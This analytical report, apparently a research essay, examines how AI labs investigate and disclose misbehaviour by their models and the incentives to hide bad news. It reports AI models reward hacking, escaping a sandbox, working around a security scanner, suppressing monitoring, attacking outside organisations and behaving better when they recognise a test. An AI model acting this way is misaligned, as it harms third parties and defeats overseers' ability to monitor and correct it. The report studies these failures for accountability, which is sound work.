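Explaining what Mythos 5 did in one transcript doesn't explain how it came to behave that way. In August, Anthropic mainly suspected its training environments, the automatically scored tasks that a model practices on during reinforcement learning. If a model can score well on a broken task only by cheating, training will teach it to cheat. This is called reward hacking, and the worry is that the habit carries over into other work.

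Anthropic had been dealing with this problem for months before the July incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version that predated these behaviors, changed the training environments and trained again.

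By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which developers try to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its main set of environments for about a month and rebuilt the system for checking them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after somebody had fixed them.

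Some flawed environments stayed in training anyway, in some cases because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why. A reviewer with a long queue and many real false alarms will tend to dismiss too much, and a team that needs new environments may welcome the dismissal. Either way, a correct flag was dropped without anyone having to hide it. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing flags.

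To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments from its own collection. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did nothing as severe. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce such behavior, but weaker evidence that they produced it in Mythos 5, which had trained on a very different mixture of tasks.

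In its September search through the training records, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in a few percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, such as the model deciding that a shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. If training had been rewarding this habit, the rate should have risen as training went on, but it didn't. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that nothing around it was real. This was true in training, and Anthropic suspects that its models have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

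### The version that staff preferred

The search found a decision that probably made things worse. Anthropic had built environments to teach models to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for admitting it. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them "much more usable", and Anthropic chose it because it expected customers to agree.

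Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. So changing this part of the training changes the behavior, but that result doesn't identify the root cause.

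The decision resembles OpenAI's choice to release the flattering GPT-4o. In both cases the company chose the version people clearly liked using, and the evidence against it was faint. Commercial pressure affected the outcome through an ordinary judgment about what customers would want. Anthropic doesn't mention a launch date, and the staff who preferred the more usable model weren't suppressing anything. Anthropic says it "won't accept this sort of compromise" with more powerful models, but outsiders will find that hard to check.

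The case also fits the prediction that a recurring behavior will become a known quirk before anyone finds its cause. Anthropic had already publicly described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalized fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning or measured it across training runs until the September inquiry, after a model had attacked real companies.

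The February rollback is evidence on the other side. Anthropic gave up three days of work on its most advanced model because of odd comments in code, even though no public failure had forced it to act. The April freeze is less clear evidence because it stopped changes to the environments but not the training itself. Both examples come from a post in which Anthropic was defending its record after a bad month, so it had reason to mention the times it was careful. But the same post also disclosed the dismissed flags, which made the company look bad.

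### What made these inquiries possible

The goblins were unusually easy to study. Counting a word takes little effort, ChatGPT's users supply new examples every day, and it's clear whether an answer contains a goblin. Recognizing biased reasoning takes judgment, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant and about what it means for a model to hold a belief. If labs mostly investigate what they can count, they will take longer to explain faults like biased reasoning, which can do far more damage than goblins.

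Stored transcripts mattered in both cases, and more so in Anthropic's. Researchers could use them to go back to the point just before a harmful decision, change one detail and see what the model did next, as many times as they liked. But Anthropic had the record of the January attack for about seven months before anyone found it, because it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact.

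Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the large search would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, which saved staff time but was risky, given how easily the reasoning in one transcript had persuaded an automated monitor. People still had to design the searches and experiments and check a share of the results, and a company has to take those people off other work. Anthropic had shown it could do this on a large scale in the spring, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. That effort focused on its internal systems and, as Anthropic admits, missed the tests run by outside partners, where the attacks were happening.

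In June, Anthropic had the transcripts, tools and staff to find the incidents, but it found none because it wasn't looking for them. It learned what to search for from OpenAI's disclosure, and the first incidents surfaced within about a day. This is the best example so far of one lab's openness leading another to investigate and publish, as expected under the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic commended OpenAI for its report and encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

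### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of the evidence in both cases comes from the companies. Engadget and SecurityWeek largely relay what OpenAI and Anthropic published, so their reports don't independently confirm the findings. Outsiders could read the goblin instruction, but they can't inspect the reward signal that OpenAI blames. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyze, though they can't examine the training that led up to it.

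METR may be able to go further. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. On October 25, XenoSpectrum described METR's independent review as still to come, so the review can't yet show whether the September explanation is right.

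METR published a different piece about Anthropic that month, which is easy to confuse with the investigation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a company document from August. They worked only from that document, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

The UK AI Security Institute has offered the most useful challenge so far. It and Anthropic published separate analyses of the institute's incident on October 23. XenoSpectrum reported that both found Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but the institute could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized a test.

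Anthropic's own figures don't settle whether it has dealt with the cause. In its simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the two newer models caused harm, they had first written, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Their lower rates could mean that Anthropic has dealt with part of the cause, or that the models have become better at behaving well when tested. In the second case, the new training works more like a patch, and the old behavior could return in a setting that doesn't look like a test.

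## Does the threat of cancellation make teams hide bad news?

OpenAI was unlikely to abandon ChatGPT over goblins, and Anthropic kept releasing models after Claude attacked real organizations. A smaller team may have much more to lose. If a sponsor can end its project for good, the team has a reason to keep quiet about anything that makes the project look hopeless.

There is little public research on whether teams inside AI labs hide bad news when their projects might be cancelled. But researchers have studied troubled software projects since the 1990s, and a US military AI program of the 1980s left a detailed record of what happened when funding depended on scheduled demonstrations.

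### Bad news travels badly even without a threat

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, measured it among students at a small American college. The students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then contacted them to ask if they knew the result.

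Dibble analyzed the answers of 309 students. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about 53% of the variation in reluctance but only about 11% of the variation in how likely they were to tell the friend, so students evidently expected to overcome much of their discomfort. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted their reluctance far better than fear of blame did.

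People hold back bad news even from strangers. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders returned more of the good-news cards than the bad-news ones, except in Madrid. The finders risked nothing by posting a card. A lab that never canceled anything would therefore still lose some warnings, because testers don't like to upset colleagues who have worked on a model for months.

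Sajeev and Crnković, in *Will They Report It?*, ran a role-play with 37 graduate students of software engineering, most of whom had work experience. Each played a project leader who alone knew of a serious fault that would later cost the client money. The leader was about to move to a better job abroad, so neither speaking up nor keeping quiet would affect his or her career. On a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 7 ("definitely no"), the students averaged 2 for telling their supervisor. If the supervisor ignored them, they averaged 3.93 for going higher, almost exactly "undecided". People may be braver in a role-play than at work, but the result suggests that a warning can easily stop at the first manager who dislikes it.

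### Software projects that could lose their money

Auditors have a professional duty to report troubled projects, and many still don't. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 auditors of computer systems and asked roughly 30 of them whether anyone had raised the alarm about a failing project. One junior auditor said it would be "career suicide" to tell an executive vice president to end a project he had championed for years. Another had never seen a report from internal auditors stop a project. But a third had warned that a new system could crash the company's core business, and the board canceled the system. The interviews help explain why people stay silent but not how often they do, because Keil relied on volunteers and stopped when the answers became repetitive.

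Experiments have given less consistent results. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much harm a project's failure would do and how much wrongdoing was involved. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed that people who think somebody should report a problem feel more responsible for reporting it inside the organization. But in the repeat, people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original finding. Wrongdoing didn't significantly affect how responsible they felt.

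A deadline can encourage people to report problems. In a laboratory experiment, Park, Im and Keil (2008, *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*) found that time urgency indirectly affected willingness to report bad news. They suggest that managers could get more reports by stressing how little time remains to correct defects before delivery. An AI lab could likewise present a launch date to its testers as the last chance to fix something.

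None of these studies tested the threat of cancellation directly. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) provides the closest evidence, from nine computer projects run by the agencies of one US state. An oversight board had to certify each project, and if it withdrew certification, the state could not pay out any more money. The researchers spent ten months in the field and interviewed 95 people, some more than once.

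The researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine projects. On one, managers kept delivering releases on schedule by quietly removing features from them. Another had paid half of its vendor budget when only a tenth of the software's functions were ready, and its reports mentioned delays without explaining them. On a third, a supervisor knew that staff couldn't finish their training by the deadline. The figures that proved it were in the monthly reports, "there in black and white," as he told the researchers, but he never marked them as a risk.

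When the board's auditors noticed evasions, they asked more questions, often in public meetings. Staff found the questions unfair or useless and became more evasive, so the auditors trusted them less and asked for more. The one project without misreporting also faced close scrutiny, which its managers resented. But they had spent time with the auditors and agreed with them on what the reports should contain.

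This is good evidence that the power to cut off money doesn't guarantee honest reports, and that hostile questioning can make reports less honest. It is weaker evidence that the threat of cancellation caused the hiding, because all nine projects answered to the same board, which left no comparison group, and staff complained mostly about public embarrassment and pointless paperwork.

Keil and colleagues also cite a rough estimate that 60% of status reports on high-risk computer projects are biased, with about 40% too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The estimate came from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers.

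Even an honest report may change nothing. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* describes an experiment in which people ignored bad news when the messenger had no official duty to report it or did not seem credible. But an official role isn't always enough. OpenAI asked its expert testers for their opinion of a GPT-4o update and released it even though they said it felt off.

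### How DARPA sold its AI program

Strategic Computing, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993, is a useful test because its managers needed demonstrations to keep their funding. The program paid for basic research on AI and faster computers, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted that it also build specific military applications. These included a battle-management system for the navy, the Pilot's Associate to advise fighter pilots, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large robot for the army that had to find its way with a camera.

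The applications gave Congress and the armed services something to look at, and DARPA expected their deadlines to move the research forward. *Putting SC to Work* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how Clint Kelly, who was in charge of the vehicle, asked researchers for a realistic schedule and found their answers too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." After strong objections, he accepted a compromise that he thought was too easy and the researchers thought was too hard.

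In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million over three and a half years. A few months later DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, half a year before what was to have been the first one, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin had no time for experimental technology, so it bought most parts off the shelf. Several of the university and company researchers who were supposed to supply the vehicle's vision software still had no contract.

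The first demonstration succeeded under its rules, which allowed the vehicle to drive without its vision system for up to a quarter of the time. The vehicle covered 1,016 meters of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace, and used its vision system for 870 of those meters. DARPA said no autonomous vehicle had ever driven nearly as fast.

### What the demonstrations did to the research

The vehicle kept surprising its engineers. Its vision system worked differently from one day to the next because it was sensitive to shadows and the sun's position. In autumn, low sunlight glittering on pebbles in the road surface interfered with the system. The first road-following program had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The next program avoided this error by treating all roads as flat. A new device that turned the camera on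 bends had the unexpected effect of making the vehicle weave until it drove off the road.

These were clues to how hard computer vision was, and a research team with more time might have studied them for their own sake. Martin increasingly worked only on what the next demonstration required. After the first demonstration, its engineers concluded they had wasted too much time on things "not appropriate to proof of concept". An outside observer worried that the schedule was encouraging Martin to cut corners, for example by using the flat-road program. Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance software was so specialized that the company couldn't test it in a parking lot.

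DARPA had also intended the vehicle to be a test bed where university researchers could try risky ideas. But in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for anyone else's. The researchers feared becoming subcontractors whose only job was to help Martin meet its milestones.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had expected this from the start and supported a separate vehicle. Carnegie Mellon University offered to build two test vans for less than $1.2 million in total, with an option for three more. Ohlander's office liked the idea partly because the vans could fail without attracting the press. Kelly resisted, worried that the vans might take money and attention from the main vehicle. Carnegie Mellon got one van running by early 1986, but DARPA canceled the other four during that year's severe budget crisis. The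 main vehicle, which DARPA needed to show to Congress, was completely overhauled the following winter.

The demonstrations clearly distorted the program's priorities, but there is much less evidence that anyone hid strange results from DARPA. Martin's staff explained their problems to the other researchers at workshops that lasted up to five days. DARPA's managers knew about the trouble and argued about what to do. According to Roland and Shiman, Martin became more eager to work with the university researchers once it saw how hard the task was, and by 1987 it was using some of their software.

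The Pilot's Associate fits the same pattern. Its 1988 demonstration counted as a success even though the system took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, six times longer than a pilot could have waited. This delay was measured and known, but it did not have to be fixed for the demonstration.

The vehicle's history is mainly an example of not looking, one of the four kinds of suppression. The public did get a more flattering picture, because Kelly invited reporters to another showing in 1986 only after the official one had gone well. The history may also leave out some concealment, since people who hide a problem seldom write it down, but an eight-ton vehicle that has driven off the road is hard to hide. A problem at an AI lab may be easier to hide, because the only sign of it may be one line in a transcript that nobody else will read.

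### OpenAI's paused models

Carnegie Mellon's van let researchers fail quietly. In 2026, OpenAI used limited internal access in a similar way for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was already a success because it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had announced that result in May.

During internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one exercise, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the contest rules called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, it tried to recover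 other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked around a security scanner that blocked it.

OpenAI paused access. It says it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that can stop a session after reviewing everything the model has done in it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

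OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, several weeks after restoring access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. The next day, it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The July 20 post doesn't mention that attack or whether the same model took part, so readers couldn't tell what the reassurance covered. OpenAI also couldn't have kept the GitHub incident entirely secret, because although it closed the submission quickly, other contestants had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries cited it.

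OpenAI had more to lose from delaying Astra in August, because it was preparing both to release the model and to sell shares to the public. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore risked giving Anthropic, a direct rival, more time to get ahead.

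But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. And the company never suggested it might cancel the model. Axios reported that OpenAI promised from the start to release Astra eventually, and it did so within weeks.

### Whether pauses make it easier to speak up

In the public cases since 2023, labs have usually responded to alarming behavior with a pause or a partial withdrawal, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people and Anthropic did when it froze changes to its training environments. OpenAI came closest to a cancellation when it retired the Nerdy personality, which was only a setting in ChatGPT.

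These cases probably make cancellation look rarer than it is, because outsiders may never hear of a model that a lab abandons before announcing it. A pause can also end one team's project even though the company continues. For example, a lab might release a model on time but drop the feature that caused the trouble, and the people who built that feature would have good reason to dread the finding.

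Still, people have less to fear from a pause than from a cancellation, so pauses should make them more honest, although the mum effect suggests they won't be completely honest. Nobody has published a comparison of how often AI testers report anomalies under each threat.

Pauses that always end in release also have a weakness. If everyone knows the model will come out next month whatever the investigation finds, managers may learn less even if staff report more. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is encouraging because the company retrained the model and tested the new safeguards on old failures before restoring access. A pause that only required waiting would be much less useful.

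### When a finding creates expensive duties

Several labs have written down what they must do if a model becomes dangerous enough. OpenAI's April 2025 preparedness framework requires safeguards before release if a model has "high" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "critical". Such thresholds make a bad result harder to ignore, but they can also give a lab a reason to avoid getting such a result.

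The strength of that reason depends on what the rule requires when nobody knows whether the model has passed the threshold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safeguards cost a lab 10 units, a thorough test costs 1, and there is an even chance that the model has passed. A lab that tests should expect to pay 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. If the rule requires safeguards for untested models, a lab that skips the test pays 10, which is 4 more. If it doesn't, the lab pays nothing and saves 6 by not testing.

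| Rule | Cost without a test | Expected cost with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards only if a test shows that the model has passed the threshold | 0 | 6 |
| Add safeguards unless a test shows that the model is below it | 10 | 6 |

A lab that cares only about cost won't test under the first rule but will under the second, because a good result saves it money. It will also prefer a test that the model is likely to pass, so someone else should check the test's quality.

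Anthropic followed something like the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It did so because the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the threshold for requiring these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. They included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block advice on making such weapons. OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it slowed Astra's release.

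Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the safeguards on the same day. It had prepared them beforehand, so an uncertain result did not have to mean a long delay. Preparing early makes an unwelcome finding less disruptive, and therefore easier to report. But once the safeguards are on and the model is selling, a lab may have little commercial reason to find out exactly what the model can do.

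A lab can also avoid a burdensome commitment by rewriting it. Axios reported that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework while Astra was on hold. OpenAI said most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it, and the changes could make it stricter. But staff who see a lab loosen a threshold just as a model approaches it may conclude that their results don't matter much.

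No public case shows a lab skipping a test to stay below a threshold, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

### Rewarding people who end their own projects

Alphabet's X, a research lab that develops ambitious technologies, rewards teams for ending projects that won't work. Its head, Astro Teller, said in a 2016 talk that colleagues applaud these teams and that X promotes their members and had paid every one of them a bonus. A team at X should therefore have less to fear from bad news than the state agencies' managers did.

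The public evidence that this works is mostly X's own account, which doesn't compare X with a similar lab that pays no such bonuses. The bonus may also matter less than working for a rich parent company that can offer people other jobs. The general idea has some experimental support. Sajeev and Crnković describe an earlier role-playing study that varied whether an organization was likely to reward or punish bad news. The likely response influenced American participants more than Singaporean ones, who responded more to whether they could keep the news hidden. Rewards may therefore work better in some places than in others.

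An AI lab would also need to change X's method before using it on surprising behavior. X wants its teams to abandon ideas that fail, but a lab will want to repair a surprising model because it may be the most capable one it has. The lab could instead reward testers whose warnings lead to a useful investigation. Testers would keep vague warnings to themselves if the lab rewarded only those that turned out to be right, and they would submit far too many if it rewarded every one.

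One auditor in Keil's interviews described a way to help managers report bad news that didn't require a bonus. When a project was out of control but its manager was afraid to miss the boss's deadline, the auditors told him "We'll be the ugly people here" and offered to take the blame for reporting the problem.

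## Does the cost of disclosure stop labs from looking?

A company that tells the public about a fault takes the blame for it and may face lawsuits, subpoenas and nervous investors. It can avoid some of this by never discovering the fault. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products such as drugs and cars, and their models show how rules meant to inform the public can discourage companies from testing. There is now some evidence about whether these economic models apply to AI labs, because in 2026 two labs disclosed that their AI models had attacked real organizations, and regulators then contacted both.

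### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

According to a well-known argument, sellers will disclose the quality of their products without being required to. If every seller knows how good its product is and can prove it for free, the best seller will do so to stand out. The second-best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller is silent. Economists call this unraveling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the argument to two papers from 1981 and list its assumptions. One is that sellers already know the quality of their products, but an AI lab doesn't know this until it tests its model.

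Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to publish test results can lead a seller who doesn't know a product's quality to skip the test, even if testing costs nothing. When publication is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something. When it is compulsory and sellers obey the law, buyers conclude that a silent seller has no results to publish, so not testing becomes safer for the seller. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found.

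In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compared the two rules in a model where firms don't know how much harm their products cause but can pay to find out. Customers know the average harm, but they can't tell whether a silent firm has tested. In this model, firms test more when they may keep bad results to themselves.

A law that makes labs publish all test results can discourage testing, as an invented example shows. Each of 100 labs has a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A lab earns 10 if customers are sure its model is safe, 2 if they are sure it is dangerous, and a proportionate amount in between, so it earns 6 if they think the two are equally likely. Under the law, customers know that a lab that publishes nothing hasn't tested, so that lab earns 6. A lab that tests has an even chance of earning 10 or 2, which also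 averages 6. Testing doesn't raise a lab's average earnings, so no lab will pay for a test.

Now suppose labs may stay silent, and the 40 that can test for less than 2.5 each do so. Twenty find that their models are safe and publish. The other 20 say nothing, and customers can't tell them from the 60 that never tested. Of these 80 silent labs, 50 have dangerous models, so customers put the chance of danger at 62.5% and a silent lab earns 5. A lab that tests has an even chance of earning 10 or 5, an average of 7.5. That is 2.5 more than it would earn without testing, so a test is worth doing if it costs less than 2.5.

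Customers get no results under the first rule, while under the second they learn which 20 models are safe but 20 labs knowingly sell dangerous ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing keeps some value for them even when they have to publish the results. But the information is usually worth less to the firm than to society, and exactly half as much if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better overall, and they found no simple way to tell which.

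The result depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. A firm that takes proper care in making its product pays nothing, so it again benefits from staying ignorant of the risk.

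In the model, the people at risk are assumed to be customers, who can refuse to buy. An organization attacked by someone else's AI agent has no such choice, so customers' suspicion of labs that stay silent does less to protect it.

More testing isn't always better, either. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that the freedom to stay silent encouraged people to spend too much on gathering information, and that it was desirable to require sellers to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that a duty to disclose gives the best outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more. AI labs usually know more, since their staff have used a model for weeks before anyone outside sees it.

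Harsher penalties for secrecy can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increased, partly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who stays silent.

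### A lab that is better off not knowing

A single lab deciding whether to run one test faces a similar calculation. In another invented example, a model has a fault with probability 0.2. If the lab releases the model without knowing about the fault, the fault has a 0.4 chance of surfacing, in which case the lab pays 15 in liability. A test costs 0.5 and always finds the fault. Acting on a fault, which includes repairing the model, informing the authorities and dealing with the publicity, costs 10.

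The lab's expected cost is 0.2 × 0.4 × 15 = 1.2 if it doesn't test and 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 if it does, so it won't test.

| | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does the lab test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.2 | 2.5 | No |
| Liability for an unknown fault rises from 15 to 60 | 4.8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Cost of acting on a found fault falls from 10 to 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Yes |

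Testing becomes worthwhile when liability exceeds 31.25 or the cost of acting drops below 3.5. Raising the chance that a fault surfaces would also help, but at the original liability of 15, that chance would have to exceed 83%.

The example assumes that releasing a model with a known fault costs the lab more than acting on the fault. If liability were 15 whether or not the lab knew, releasing the faulty model would cost 0.4 × 15 = 6, so the lab would release it rather than spend 10 to act on the fault. To prevent this, liability for a known fault has to exceed 25. Most people would agree that a company deserves a heavier penalty for a danger it knew about, but a penalty heavy enough to stop the lab from releasing a model with a known fault also gives it a reason not to look for faults.

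Both changes in the table have drawbacks. A lab can't pay more than it owns, so very high liability may not worry a small company. A lab can also make a fault less burdensome to act on by patching it secretly, which makes testing worthwhile but leaves the public uninformed.

People who commented on the 2026 incidents mostly wanted to make it less damaging for labs to find and report problems. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz interviewed Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school, who said that policy should "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". He feared that companies would hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where companies need both a reason to come forward and credible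 consequences if they don't act.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identified an incentive problem similar to the one in the example. If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company benefits from doing a worse one or none. They also warned that while reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose information will draw more scrutiny than those that don't.

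### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged an intrusion, and its staff shut the attacker out. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. The company said it didn't know which model the system used and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

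OpenAI (2026) came forward on July 21, saying that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact. OpenAI didn't say when its team noticed the activity, so it is hard to know how much longer the attack would have lasted if Hugging Face had been less alert.

It is also hard to know how voluntary the disclosure was. Arnold and Llerena thought state incident-reporting laws arguably didn't require it. But Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and was working with outside forensic specialists. OpenAI had to consider that somebody might trace the agents back to it, which would look much worse than coming forward.

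The first account was brief, and outsiders pressed for more. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions on July 23 because the company was still investigating. On July 28, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, while OpenAI added what Fortune described as a seven-bullet update to its statement. OpenAI now disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on other services during the incident and a few more in other tests.

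OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models, a research prototype it never planned to release, and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it makes the behavior harder to study.

### METR's inquiry

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the evidence. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

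The inquiry also changed the explanation for the break-in. In July, OpenAI said its models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a general way to cheat. Locking away the answers would therefore not remove their main reason for breaking in.

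OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose which dates to cover, leaving out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own systems. The investigators also didn't assess how OpenAI ran its own investigation or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

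METR disclosed in a footnote that its investigators had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this worry had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that concern about the consequences of disclosure influenced a published account of surprising behavior, although here the pressure was on the outside investigators. It also suggests that voluntary inquiries are likely to be somewhat gentler than compulsory ones.

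Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 is a better test of a lab's willingness to publish. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed the attacks, so neither was about to expose the company. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion. Funding pressure was very high, and Anthropic still searched its records and published what it found.

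Disclosure was easier for Anthropic because it had to warn the victims anyway, and they might have made the incident public. OpenAI had also just admitted to something larger, so Anthropic's news was less of a shock than it would have been a month earlier.

### What California sued over

Soon after the attack, a coalition of states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI to demand information about it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the incident as a failure of safeguards and oversight. According to the trade publication Forkast, the states also warned OpenAI that it could face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents, including its safety policies and testing procedures.

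California went further and sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and filed the suit on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a right the whole community shares.

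California's case against OpenAI centers on the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced and reported to the police before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI's candor did not cause the lawsuit. But OpenAI's later disclosures did give Bonta evidence to cite. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

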